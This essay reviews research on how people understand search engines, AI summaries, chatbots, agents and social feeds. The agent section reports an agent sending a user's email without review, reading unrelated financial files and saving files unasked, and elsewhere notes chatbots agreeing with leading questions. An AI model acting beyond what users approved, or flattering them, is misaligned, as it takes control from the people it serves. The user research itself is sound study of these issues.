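| How often the search words appear on it | 11 |
| Its popularity or number of visits | 7 |
| Its relevance | 5 |
| How many of the search words it contains | 3 |
| Where on the page the words appear | 2 |
| Whether the words appear together | 2 |
| How specific it is | 1 |
| How important its source is | 1 |
| Whether it is sponsored | 1 |

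Several of these are plausible signals. "Relevance" explains very little, since an engine has to work out which pages are relevant. Links from other pages are missing, though they were central to Google's original ranking method. When students mentioned popularity, they meant how many people visit a page or click on it. The Washington students rarely drew link analysis either. Users can see the search words on a page but not who links to it. Zhang concludes that the students built their models of search engines mainly from what the system showed them.

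In *Investigating searchers' mental models to inform search explanations*, Thomas, von Billerbeck and colleagues later asked more than 400 people similar questions in an online survey and interviewed 11 others in person. Participants had a good understanding of popularity, wording and personalisation (adjusting results to the person searching). They understood little about recency (how new a page is) or diversity (deliberately mixing different kinds of results). Someone who doesn't know that an engine may mix results might think it a mistake when a search for "jaguar" brings up both the car and the animal.

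Participants also had wrong ideas about payment for ranking. The mistake is easy to make, because companies can pay Google for advertisements but not for a place in its ordinary results. One student Zhang interviewed said that companies pay Google to be "the suggested sites", which Zhang presents as something students widely know, but it isn't clear whether the student meant advertisements or ordinary results. The difference matters to anyone with a website. Hendry and Efthimiadis give the example of a marketing manager whose company has dropped off the first page, and who has heard that buying keywords from Google is the only remedy. If she believes it, she may never try to improve the site.

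### Did labels teach people what they know?

Thomas and colleagues noticed that people were familiar with the ranking concepts that are already marked on results pages. Advertisements carry an "ad" marker, and engines highlight the search words in each result. They suggest that more labels of this kind may be useful. But the survey can't show that the existing labels taught people these concepts, because nearly everyone who searches the web has seen them, and so there was no group without them to compare.

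People may have understood these concepts anyway. Someone who types words and gets back pages containing them can work out keyword matching without any highlighting. Search companies may also choose to label things that users already recognise and care about.

Two of the survey's other findings fit the explanation badly. People understood popularity, although an ordinary results page does not usually mark pages as popular. They were also confused about payment, even though "ad" markers point it out. A label can make people aware of a concept without giving them a correct understanding of it. An "ad" marker, for example, shows that somebody paid for one item, but users have to work out for themselves that nobody paid for the position of the unmarked items.

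Researchers could test whether a new label, such as "ranked higher because it is recent", helps people understand how search engines use recency. They would show the label to a randomly chosen half of the participants and test everyone's understanding before and after several days of searching. If only the group with the label improved, the label would be the likely cause.

### AI-written answers on the results page

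In 2024, Google began placing AI Overviews, which are summaries written by an LLM, at the top of many results pages. A search engine used to find and rank pages that other people had written, but now it also writes its own text, which can contain claims that none of the cited pages support.

Whether people see an AI-written summary depends heavily on how they word their search. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) ran 11,372 queries in each of seven countries. Questions produced an AI-written answer 49% of the time, statements 16%, and searches for a particular website 4%. Two people looking up the same vaccine can get very different pages because one typed a question. Muramatsu and Pratt's participants already struggled to see how small changes in wording affected their results, and here the effect is much larger than a change in order.

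The same researchers randomly assigned people to see either AI-written or traditional results for nine searches, on topics from gun control to vaccine schedules, and asked how credible the information was. The answers measure trust, but a person can trust a summary without having any idea how the engine produced it. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) also examines how summaries affect people's judgements, and suggests that a summary may act as an anchor, a first impression that influences how a person interprets everything they read afterwards.

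*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) used browsing records and found that people clicked on a source cited in an AI Overview in only about 1% of visits. People also clicked less overall on pages with an Overview and were more likely to end their browsing session there. These differences remained after accounting for differences between individuals and for the kinds of query that tend to produce an Overview.

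The records can't show whether people believe the summaries have been checked. Some users may think Google has verified the answer. Others may doubt it but not care enough to check, or may not have noticed the links. Why they don't check matters most when a mistake could do harm. The same paper cites a 2025 study of searches about baby care and pregnancy in which 84% of results pages had an AI Overview. The summaries gave inconsistent information and often lacked medical warnings.

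These studies measure trust, attitudes and clicks, so they don't show which of the older misconceptions people have carried over to AI answers. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) examines beliefs more directly, but for chatbots built into other software. Several of the older misconceptions could easily carry over to AI summaries. Someone who thinks that search results are prepared in advance may think that Google looked the summary up, when an LLM wrote it. Someone who believes that editors choose the pages may assume that an editor has also read the summary. People who believe that companies pay for their ranking could come to believe that companies also pay to be cited.

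What-if questions like those in the cash-machine study would be a good way to find out how people think Google's summaries work. A researcher could ask what would happen if two people typed the same question at the same moment, or if every page a summary cited contained the same error. People who expect the two summaries to match word for word probably think of them as stored text, and those who expect Google to catch the error probably think someone or something checks the facts.

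## What do people think chatbots do?

To judge whether people's beliefs about chatbots such as ChatGPT are right, we first need a rough account of how the LLMs behind them produce answers.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

During training, a company runs huge amounts of text through the LLM and adjusts billions of numbers inside it until it is good at predicting how a passage continues. Further training, partly on people's ratings of its answers, makes it more useful in conversation. The finished model consists of those numbers and has no library of documents to consult, although it can reproduce some of its training text word for word, which researchers call memorisation.

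When a user sends a message, the chatbot's software combines it with the earlier messages and some instructions from the company. The LLM then calculates a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. Suppose after "The capital of Australia is", the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 90% and "Sydney" 8%. The software usually picks with some randomness, so about one answer in twelve would name Sydney, in a sentence just as fluent as the correct one.

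Many chatbots can also search the web. The software runs a search, adds passages from the pages it finds to the user's message, and has the LLM write an answer from both. Degachi, Kernan Freire and colleagues (2025) explain in *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search* that this method, retrieval-augmented generation, makes answers more accurate. But the LLM still writes the answer, so the cited pages may not support it, as with Google's AI summaries. Chatbots also answer some questions without searching.

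Chatting with an LLM does not change the numbers inside it. A chatbot can refer to something the user said five minutes ago because the software resends the earlier messages with each new one. Some chatbots also carry information between conversations by saving notes about the user, or finding old chats, and adding them to the new conversation. The company may also keep conversations and train a later model on them, depending on its policy and the user's settings. If that model memorises a private detail, it could repeat that detail to a stranger.

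### Magic, super searcher or stochastic parrot

Zhang, Yao and colleagues interviewed 19 people, nearly all ChatGPT users, in the summer of 2023 for *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2024). Participants drew what they thought happened to their messages and explained their drawings aloud. The researchers sorted 18 of the participants into three groups by their mental model of how a chatbot answers.

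| Mental model | Participants | How the chatbot produces an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Magic | 4 | A message goes in and an answer comes out, by some unknown process |
| Super searcher | 8 | It searches the internet or a database for keywords and combines what it finds |
| Stochastic parrot | 6 | A single trained model generates the answer word by word, partly at random |

The magic model is a functional model that includes almost no explanation of how the chatbot works. It lets users predict that a message will get an answer, but not when the answer will be wrong or where the message might end up. One woman with this model called ChatGPT a black box and said she had never thought about how it worked. She wasn't worried about other people seeing what she typed, because they couldn't tell whether it was true. A man aged 65 or older with the same model gave ChatGPT detailed medical diagnoses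 and considered the help worth the loss of privacy.

People with the super searcher model can correctly expect better answers on subjects that many web pages cover, since an LLM has usually seen more training text about them. But they may assume that every claim in an answer comes from a page somewhere, which leaves them unprepared for invented references. One participant thought that humans helped to write the answers, like the students who believed that a person did their web searches. The super searcher model has become more accurate since 2023 because many chatbots now search the web, though whether the model is right can depend on the question.

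The stochastic parrot model explains why a chatbot can state falsehoods fluently and answer the same question differently at different times. On its own, it doesn't explain how a chatbot can report this morning's news, because it leaves out web search. All six participants who held this model had technical backgrounds, but so did three participants who held one of the other models.

These six were also better informed about privacy. Four of them already knew that ChatGPT users could stop OpenAI from training on their conversations, compared with one of the other 13 participants. But three of the four were reluctant to use the setting, because in August 2023 the easy-to-find switch also turned off their chat history. A separate form let people opt out and keep their history, but no participant found it without help.

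### What happens to what people type

Zhang and colleagues also asked participants how they thought ChatGPT used their messages to improve. Eight thought their messages were used only to gauge which answers had satisfied them. They were partly right, since companies do train models on ratings, but companies can also train them on the conversations themselves. One woman could not see how the zip code she had typed could affect a future answer, so she found it hard to imagine a leak.

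Another ten understood that their messages could become training data. All three participants who brought up memorisation before the interviewer did were in this group, and two had changed their behaviour because of it. One hesitated to ask ChatGPT to review her short stories. The other had seen a coding assistant complete a classmate's name with the classmate's school ID number, and he never pasted much of an unpublished paper into a single session.

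The interviewers then explained memorisation to the other 16 participants. Most remained unconcerned, often because they had not shared anything they considered sensitive. Four were surprised and more worried than before, and three of them said they might change what they shared. The study didn't track whether they did.

Two of the ten believed that their messages trained a personal version of ChatGPT that nobody else used. One had noticed that the answers improved during a conversation, which happens because the software resends the earlier messages with each new one. The other, the short-story writer, didn't want to share her account in case someone else's messages spoiled her version, yet she also feared that her stories would shape what other users received. Her worry about sharing an account would be more reasonable today, since a chatbot that saves notes could mix up two people's preferences.

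People's beliefs about data are only one influence on what they disclose. The participants shared more when they thought the chatbot could make good use of the information, and almost all took some precautions, such as leaving out names. Zhang and colleagues also read 200 ChatGPT conversations, chosen to include many with personal details. In one, a user had ChatGPT play a therapist and gradually revealed more as it offered advice. Other users pasted in emails containing someone else's name and phone number. These conversations don't show what the users thought would happen to the information.

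*Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (2025) reports on another set of 21 interviews, about chatbots and the services connected to them. Participants had a simpler picture of third-party ecosystems, such as ChatGPT's, than of first-party ones, such as Google Gemini's. They also trusted the third-party ones more and had fewer concerns about them. The paper attributes the higher trust to the simpler picture. This is plausible, because a person who doesn't know that another company receives their data has no reason to worry about it. But interviews alone can't rule out other causes, such as what people already thought of Google.

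### Two explanations at once

Sorting people into types can make their beliefs look tidier than they are. Degachi and colleagues interviewed 16 regular users, most of them with master's degrees, and watched them complete four search tasks with chatbots built for the study. Nearly all said a chatbot uses an LLM and data from the internet. But when they discussed a particular answer, they often described a database. One participant explained that the system calculates the probability of the next word, then said it "finds some corresponding resources in this database" and puts a response together.

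A chatbot with web search both looks things up and predicts words, so believing that chatbots do both needn't be a contradiction, although Degachi and colleagues treat it as one. The mistake is to think that a chatbot looks things up in its training data. The participants' more serious problem was that their knowledge was too general. Eleven of the 16 were unclear about how the data, the model and their question combined to produce an answer, so they could rarely explain why they had received a particular response.

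Three of the four chatbots listed web links under their answers, but only three participants recognized the links as evidence that the chatbot had searched the web. Others weren't sure what the links were for, because they had seen chatbots invent links or add them after writing the answer.

The participants had a better practical grasp of conversation history. They asked follow-up questions that made sense only with the earlier messages, and some started a new chat when the chatbot seemed stuck. This is a sound tactic because a new chat leaves out the text that was influencing the answers. One participant did it because they believed the chatbot was looking through all the other chats. The same person thought answer quality depended on how busy the website was, although random variation could give the same impression.

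### Conflicting ways to write a prompt

In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour and colleagues watched 20 people use Copilot, the chatbot built into Microsoft's Edge browser. Participants thought aloud while they looked up the health benefits and drawbacks of a cooking ingredient and planned a weekend trip.

Almost everyone had a strategy for writing prompts, but the strategies conflicted. Some people wrote long, descriptive prompts because they believed a more detailed question gets a more detailed answer. Others kept their prompts short or split them up because they thought Copilot misses details in long ones. Some wrote as they would to a person. They learned these habits from trial and error, friends and social media, and nobody mentioned guidance from the companies that make chatbots.

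When Copilot didn't find what they wanted, participants frequently blamed themselves for not writing a better prompt. Sometimes they may have been right, since wording does affect answers. But someone who always blames the prompt will keep rewriting it even when the chatbot can't do the task, and won't learn its limits. Participants also commonly believed that the same question would get the same answer later if Copilot's sources had not changed. The answer may still differ, because the software picks words partly at random.

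Participants most often thought of Copilot as a search engine that summarises its results. This is close to the truth, since Copilot bases its answers on a Bing search and displays messages such as "searching for vegetarian restaurants near Soho" as it works. Most agreed that it chose information by popularity, but they disagreed about what popularity meant. Their suggestions included the top search results, the pages with the most clicks, the claims that appeared on the most pages, and answers that other users had liked.

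Cited sources made participants trust Copilot's answers more, and most felt no need to open the links. When one participant asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme, Copilot cited a page about SAGE & THYME, a training course on talking to people in distress. The participant first thought the page was reliable because it seemed to come from a health service. When the interviewer asked what the page was about, the participant realized it was irrelevant, but still thought the answer was probably correct because it sounded logical.

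Participants said they would check anything with real consequences, usually with a search engine. This can catch an invented claim, but it is less useful when Copilot has accurately summarised a bad page, because the search may bring up the same page.

All 20 participants came from one university, 17 were women, and their average age was 25. Students are used to citations that somebody has checked, so they may trust citations more than other people do. Several participants had used Bard, which Google renamed in early 2024, so some of the interviews may be older than the 2026 publication date suggests. No comparison group used Copilot without citations. The study therefore shows how some students reason about cited answers but doesn't measure how much the citations increased their trust.

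### What the wider public believes

Larger surveys suggest that people outside universities also commonly believe chatbots look up answers. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) reports on a survey that asked people what AI does when it answers a prompt.

| What AI is doing | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing what words should come next, based on patterns it learned | 28% |
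| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing on an answer that a human in the background writes | 6% |

Guessing among four options would give 25% correct answers, so 28% is a poor result. Regular users did no better, with 27% choosing next-word prediction and 44% choosing the database. Frequent use doesn't seem to be enough to teach people how a chatbot works. But respondents could choose only one answer, so the question could not identify people who believe in both prediction and a database, as many did in the Dutch interviews by Degachi and colleagues. Some people may also have chosen "database" because they had seen a chatbot search the web.

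These misunderstandings now affect many people. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 87% of US adults had heard of AI chatbots by February 2026, up from 72% two years earlier. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 49% use them, based on a Pew survey of 5,119 adults.

People may know more about what chatbots get wrong than about how they work. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Of those who used LLMs, 82% knew about hallucinations (false but plausible statements by an LLM), and 68% said they had come across some. The researchers recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email, so the respondents were probably better informed than the public. A few learned about hallucinations from the survey, and one of them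 wrote that its example made every answer they had ever received from AI feel unreliable.

People also differ in what they think chatbots are for and whose interests they serve. In *From promises to practice*, Mehmood and colleagues (2025) studied what users believe about LLMs in their own lives and in society. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) summarise these beliefs in *From Use to Oversight* as ranging from seeing LLMs as helpful tools to seeing them as suspicious actors. Such views don't depend on a particular idea of how chatbots work. Two people could both think that a chatbot searches a database, while only one suspects the company of choosing what it finds.

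### Does the chatbot have a mind?

Some users believe that chatbots think, want or feel. A person could believe that ChatGPT reasons without believing that it feels anything. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, distinguish intelligence, such as reasoning and planning, from experience, such as emotions and consciousness. *Portraying large language models as machines tools or companions* (2025) found that people attributed capacities related to the mind most often, then those related to the heart, and those related to the body least. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) report in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* that the way others describe an LLM can change these beliefs.

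These findings rank the capacities but don't measure what share of users believe that a chatbot has a mind. The interviews give only a rough indication. Six of the 16 participants in the study by Degachi and colleagues compared chatbots to people, such as entry-level assistants or salesmen. Some said that the chatbot intended to please them and therefore oversold its abilities. But people can compare a chatbot to an assistant without believing that it is conscious. They may also change how they think of it during a conversation. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) analysed real chats and conjectured that users start out treating the chatbot like a machine and come to treat it more like a person.

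Thinking of a chatbot as a person can lead to useful predictions, much as the valve theory does for thermostats. Someone who thinks the chatbot wants to please may expect it to agree with a leading question. It often will, partly because people tend to rate agreeable answers highly and companies train on those ratings. But thinking of it as a person can also suggest motives that aren't there. One Copilot user noticed an opinionated article among its citations and concluded that the AI, forbidden to give its own opinion, "just sneaks in an article".

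### When the chatbot can act

An agent is an AI system that can take actions, such as browsing the web, sending email or buying things. The LLM writes a command, and the surrounding software carries it out. Users of an agent therefore need to know what it can do, what it may do without asking, and how it will interpret their request.

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's computer and can read and write files and send email. All had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw. They rated the agent from 1 to 5 after each of five tasks.

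| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The task was to write and send an email, but all 20 students objected when OpenClaw sent it without showing it to them first. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret": the agent did competent work but went further than the user would have allowed. One student admitted having told OpenClaw to send the email, but still thought it should have waited for a person to review it. The students knew that the agent could send email, but they had not expected it to treat their request as final approval.

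The researchers suggest the students wanted control because an email reaches someone else and cannot be taken back. That would explain why the assignment check caused less concern despite its higher stakes, since the students could verify the result before submitting anything. But the email task had the lowest success rating, so the agent's poorer work may account for some of the lost trust. It was also the only task in which the agent contacted another person, and the researchers acknowledge they can't separate the possible causes.

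Some surprises came from actions the students had not requested. In the scheduling task, eight of the 20 students were surprised that OpenClaw had saved a file on the computer. Several also noticed that it read unrelated financial documents while looking for the tuition deadline. Using a chatbot that only answers questions gives people little reason to expect either action.

Software practitioners have this problem too. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey, found that they often understand agents mainly through what they can see. How closely they watch an agent depends on the risk, how much they trust the agent, and how tired or busy they are. The study recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for. For example, an agent allowed to delete files could stay within its permissions and still delete the wrong ones when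 asked to tidy a folder.

Users can't easily apply what they learn about one agent's permissions to another either. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes three common arrangements: the user approves each action, an AI model reviews actions automatically, or the user sets rules in advance. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents and systems proposed by researchers, and found that approaches vary widely. In some designs, ordinary software enforces a rule the same way every time, while in others an AI model judges whether an action complies, and its judgement can vary. If a user types "never send email without asking me", one agent may therefore block every unapproved email, while another may sometimes send one anyway.

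## How do these beliefs form, and why do they resist correction?

Most people are never taught how a search engine or chatbot works, so they build a mental model from familiar tools and people, the interface, their first successes and failures, other users, and the words used to describe the system. Later, they often change the model's details but keep its overall structure.

### Borrowing from the familiar

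People who hold the valve theory of thermostats base it on taps and gas pedals, and people who think ChatGPT looks up keywords base that belief on search engines. People also assume that software does a job the way they would do it themselves, as the staff of a university human resources department did in *How it Works*, a 2007 field study by Tullio, Dey and colleagues.

The researchers put screens outside four managers' offices. Each screen showed a colour between red and green to indicate how interruptible the manager was at that moment. For three months beforehand, software had asked each manager once an hour how interruptible they were. It had learned to predict the answers from sensor readings, including keyboard and mouse activity, open windows on the computer and sound in the office. Over six weeks, the researchers interviewed eight people who reported to these managers, once before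 the screens went up and four times afterwards. None of the eight knew anything about programming or machine learning.

Before the screens arrived, staff looked at the door, listened for voices and sometimes checked the manager's online calendar to decide whether to interrupt. They expected the software to use similar clues. They correctly named talking as an input, but the calendar was among the inputs they named most often, and the software never read anyone's schedule.

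### What people learned from the screens

By the end of the study, participants had dropped wrong guesses without discovering anything new. They named fewer inputs, and a larger share of those were correct, but the average number of correct inputs was 2.1 in the first week and 2.0 in the last.

Participants sometimes ruled out an input for poor reasons. One ruled out cameras as "too Big Brother" and happened to be right. Another ruled out sound, which the software did use, because the colour hadn't changed after she talked with her manager in the office.

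Participants' ideas about how the software turned these inputs into a colour barely changed. They fell into four groups.

| How the screen gets its colour | Participants |
|---|---|
| The software applies a chain of yes/no rules, such as "red if the manager is on the phone" | 2 |
| The software recognises what the manager is doing and looks it up in a list of priorities | 2 |
| The software compares current activity with past levels, such as the manager's average | 3 |
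| The manager sets the colour by hand | 1 |

The comparison with past activity was the closest to the truth. Tullio and colleagues think the smooth colour scale helped suggest it, because a continuous scale implies a continuous quantity. But all the participants saw the same scale, and only about half interpreted it that way.

The participant who believed that managers set the colour by hand kept this belief throughout the study. When an interviewer asked why a screen would be red while the manager was free, the participant replied that the manager might have finished her work and not "hit the key". The participant could explain any mismatch between the screen and the manager this way, so no mismatch could disprove the belief. Another participant, who had noticed a screen flickering between colours, added a "confused" state to an otherwise unchanged model. The psychologist Neville Moray called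 this habit of fitting new evidence into an existing model "cognitive lockup".

The researchers had tried to help participants in one of the two buildings by also listing on the screens up to three inputs that were influencing the colour most, such as talking. These participants did no better than the others at naming inputs. When they learned of an unfamiliar input from the screen, they had almost always forgotten it by the next interview. The participant who thought the colour was controlled manually was in this group, and took the list as the manager's justification for the chosen colour.

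Tullio and colleagues suggest that this information was too low-level, since a list of inputs doesn't show how the software combines them. Someone who thinks the software follows yes/no rules and someone who thinks it takes averages can both read "talking" on the screen and feel confirmed.

Eight people are a small sample, and describing the same model to an interviewer each week may have reinforced it. The participants also had little need for a better one. In 43 short surveys completed at the office doors, people said only nine times that they had relied on the screen to decide whether to interrupt.

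### First impressions

A system's early successes or failures can affect how people judge it later. *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions* (2022), by Nourani, Roy and colleagues, describes an experiment with 110 university students. The students used a program that searched 30 cooking videos for actions and objects, and checked whether kitchen staff were following nine rules. One rule allowed pineapples on no more than three days a week.

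Of the nine rules, four involved things the program recognised reliably, such as carrots, four involved things it often got wrong, such as pineapples, and one was there to check that students were paying attention. All the students worked through the same rules, but 57 began with those the program handled well and 53 with those it handled badly.

Students who saw the program succeed first made significantly more mistakes about whether staff had followed the rules than students who saw it fail first. The order had a modest influence, accounting for about 6% of the variation in mistakes (partial eta squared of 0.058). Students who saw the program fail first underestimated its accuracy on the things it recognised well, an effect of about the same size (0.056), and were less confident in their estimates.

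Nourani and colleagues conclude that early successes led students to rely on the program too much, while early failures made them rely more on themselves. This is plausible, but tiredness or carelessness could also explain the results, because students who began with the easy rules reached the hard ones near the end of a task that took about 20 minutes.

The researchers also say that students who saw successes first formed a better mental model, but these students were better only at estimating the program's strengths. The two groups did not differ significantly in their estimates of its weaknesses or in how well they predicted whether it would match a particular video frame to a search. Students got about 60% of these predictions right, when guessing would have given 50%.

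First impressions may also last longer than later ones. Nourani and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues in which early errors reduced people's reliance on a model, while later errors reduced it only temporarily.

### Other users and social feeds

People also get theories from each other, and researchers have studied these theories most closely on social media. A feed such as Facebook's is a list of posts that a program selects and orders for each user. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, report that users often don't know the program exists. According to Joho the Blog's rough notes on a 2017 talk by Karrie Karahalios, one of the researchers, only 38% of people knew about the selection. People who don't know about it may explain a friend's missing posts by the state of the friendship, as the user quoted in the paper's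 title did.

*First I "like" it, then I hide it* (2016) describes interviews with 40 Facebook users before, during and after they saw alternative displays of what Facebook's software had selected, and identifies ten folk theories. One was the personal engagement theory, that clicking on and liking someone's posts brings more of them. Users who saw displays with "seams", visible hints about what the software was doing, quickly came up with theories. Quartz reports that the researchers compared the ten theories with Kempton's thermostat theories.

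A theory can spread before anyone has used the system it describes. In 2016, BuzzFeed News reported that Twitter would order posts by algorithm instead of chronologically. Users posted a great many tweets in response, although they had not yet seen the change and had to rely on what they had heard about algorithms elsewhere.

Metaphors probably help theories spread, because they are short and need no technical knowledge. French and Hancock (2017), in *What's the Folk Theory?*, collected metaphors for Facebook's News Feed and Twitter from 3,375 people. They then used a second sample of 1,547 to group the metaphors into folk theories, and repeated the analysis with another 1,597. The metaphors researchers have found for these feeds include a "rational assistant", an "unwanted observer", a "transparent platform" and a "corporate black box", and the last two are hard to reconcile.

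Contradictory theories about a feed can survive because users can rarely test one against the other. Suppose a woman likes her cousin's baby photos, then sees more of them and concludes that her likes were the cause. Her brother, who thinks Facebook promotes whatever is popular with everyone, points out that the photos already had hundreds of likes. Both theories fit what happened. To test them, the siblings would need to compare the same feed with and without her likes, which they can't do. They also don't see the posts that the program left out. Both theories may even be partly right, since a feed can combine many signals, but people tend to prefer a familiar explanation with a single cause.

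Discussion with other users does not necessarily remove these disagreements, because it gives people more theories to choose from but no better way to test them. Participants in the office study rarely discussed the screens, partly because some thought it would be cheating, and they kept their four different accounts. Social media users discuss their feeds constantly and still hold contradictory theories.

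### How someone describes the system

A label can change what people expect before they type a word. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), Khadpe and colleagues told two groups of participants that a travel-booking chatbot was modelled on a competent person, either a "trained professional travel assistant" or a "shrewd travel executive". They told two other groups that it was modelled on a "toddler" or an "inexperienced teenager", and gave a fifth group no description. One of five trained customer-support workers played the chatbot, without knowing which description the participant had read. The analysis covered 140 people, who gave ratings from 1 to 5.

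| Rating | Toddler or teenager | Professional or executive | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected usability, before the chat | 2.41 | 3.10 | 12% |
| Usability, after the chat | 4.02 | 3.58 | 6% |
| Willingness to keep using it | 4.25 | 3.42 | 12% |

People who expected the chatbot to be like a toddler found it easier to use than people who expected it to be like a professional. The researchers explain this as a contrast effect, in which people judge a system by how it compares with their expectations. The workers behind the chatbot were good at the job, so people with low expectations were pleasantly surprised. A bad chatbot described as a toddler would presumably not have seemed as easy to use.

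In a second experiment with 120 people and five descriptions, only "toddler" clearly increased willingness to keep using the chatbot. It scored 4.42, compared with 3.35 for "trained professional". But low expectations also made people less interested in trying the chatbot. When 80 other people read a description without using it, their interest averaged 2.95 for the competent descriptions and 1.50 for the others. A company therefore has a reason to advertise competence even if it leads to disappointment later.

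People can also form beliefs about a chatbot's motives from a single statement. Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) had 310 people talk to a mental health chatbot in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*. They told a third of them that it cared about users, a third that it had no motives, and a third that it would try to manipulate them. MIT News reported in *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* that 88% of the first group and 79% of the second believed this, but only 44% of the third did.

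The 160 people who used a chatbot based on the language model GPT-3 rated its trustworthiness from 1 to 7. The average was 5.13 among those told it was caring, 4.59 among those told it had no motives, and 3.81 among those told it was manipulative. The gap between caring and manipulative is about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large for the effect of one statement. The other 150 people used ELIZA, a much cruder rule-based program from the 1960s, and rated it about 2 whatever they had been told. A description seems to matter less when the system is obviously bad.

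MIT News describes a feedback loop in which people who think the chatbot cares write more positively and receive more positive answers. The detailed results support only part of this. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that when GPT-3 users thought the chatbot was manipulative, both sides' messages became more negative as the conversation went on. When users thought it was caring, their own messages showed no significant trend. The researchers grouped people in this analysis by what they had come to believe, so an unpleasant conversation may have caused the belief instead of the other way round.

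Chen and colleagues tested descriptions of LLMs in general. In November 2024, they randomly assigned 470 US adults to watch no video or one of three, each under five minutes long, presenting LLMs as machines, tools or companions. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far LLMs had each of 40 mental capacities. Those who saw the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. The video raised ratings for cognitive capacities, such as remembering things (from 4.47 to 5.00), and emotional ones (from 1.62 to 2.15), but not for physical ones, such as feeling tired. It did not increase trust in LLMs, and participants who watched it reported less trust than those who saw the tool video.

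In August 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and found a similar effect on beliefs. This time, participants also answered eight factual questions with the help of an AI's responses. All four groups gave the same answer as the AI 74% to 77% of the time, so the videos had little effect on overall reliance. But when a response contradicted itself, people who had seen the machine video agreed with it 57% of the time, compared with 62% for all participants.

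### Does experience correct mistakes?

The second companion experiment also offers some evidence that using a system can weaken a belief. Some participants rated LLMs' mental capacities before the factual questions and others afterwards. Those who had seen the companion video rated cognitive capacities at 5.83 if asked before the questions and 5.41 if asked after. The tool group's ratings were 5.33 and 4.79. But the difference was not significant across all the groups together, and the researchers had made half of the AI's responses contradict themselves. It is also debatable whether a lower rating is more accurate.

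A game provides a clearer test, because the player finds out the right answer. Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues, in *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* (2020), studied people playing with an AI called WordBot. WordBot gave one-word hints, and the player tried to guess the secret word. The researchers divided what a player could know about WordBot into three components:

- Global behaviour is how it plays overall. WordBot didn't remember earlier games and rarely changed its hints after a wrong guess.
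- Knowledge distribution is which subjects it knows. About 35% of its hints for places were bad, but only 11% for food.
- Local behaviour is how it produces a single hint. It gave a synonym 29% of the time and an antonym 11% of the time.

The researchers had to watch WordBot play to learn much of this. Its hints for "paris" were "city", "usa" and "plant", which were worse than someone who knew only how it was built would have expected, because it had access to a database with plenty of facts about Paris.

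In an online study of 89 people, Gero and colleagues compared players who won more often with those who won less often. The weaker players were more inclined to believe that WordBot adjusted its hints to their guesses (4.6, compared with 3.9 for the stronger players) and remembered past games (4.4, compared with 3.6), as a human partner would. The weaker players also overestimated how often it gave antonyms. The two groups' beliefs about which subjects WordBot knew did not differ significantly.

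A better mental model may have helped people win, but winning may also have improved their mental model, since a player who guesses quickly sees fewer hints and is less likely to see a confusing one. But people who played ten games understood WordBot no better than people who played five.

When 11 other people played while thinking aloud, they often changed their minds after a surprise. One was baffled to receive both "chill" and "hectic" as hints. Some players invented justifications for strange hints, while others immediately blamed the AI. Many revised their mental model when the game revealed the secret word, because they could then see how the hints related to it.

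In most of the studies where experience failed to correct mistakes, users had no such moment. The office workers never learned how the software had chosen a colour. Listeners who had received only basic instructions understood a music recommender no better after using it for five days. Regular users of AI were no more likely than others to know that chatbots predict words.

This comparison is only suggestive, because the studies differ in many other ways and five extra games is not much experience. But even clear evidence helps only if people notice that it conflicts with what they believe. Search results arrive in under a second, which is strong evidence that no person is looking them up, yet a few of the students in Zhang's web study still believed that a person was.

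## When can users predict what a complex system will do?

People can predict what some very complicated systems will do, yet they fail to predict some programs that a student could write in an afternoon. For example, most of us could guess whether an LLM would say a social media post is about politics, although we couldn't follow the billions of calculations behind its answer.

### Three conditions for a predictable algorithm

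Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, propose that people can predict an algorithm if and only if it meets three conditions:

- **Available:** the idea behind the algorithm comes readily to mind. Likes appear on every post, so people soon think of them as a reason for a feed's order. Nobody would guess that a feed ranks posts by how many bananas their authors ate that day.
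- **Compact:** people can treat what the algorithm does as a single idea. "Likes, minus toxicity, plus recency" is three ideas. This depends on the person, since a doctor may see one disease where a patient sees a list of symptoms.
- **Aligned:** the algorithm applies the idea as the person would. A feed that puts the funniest posts first is not aligned for someone with a different sense of humour.

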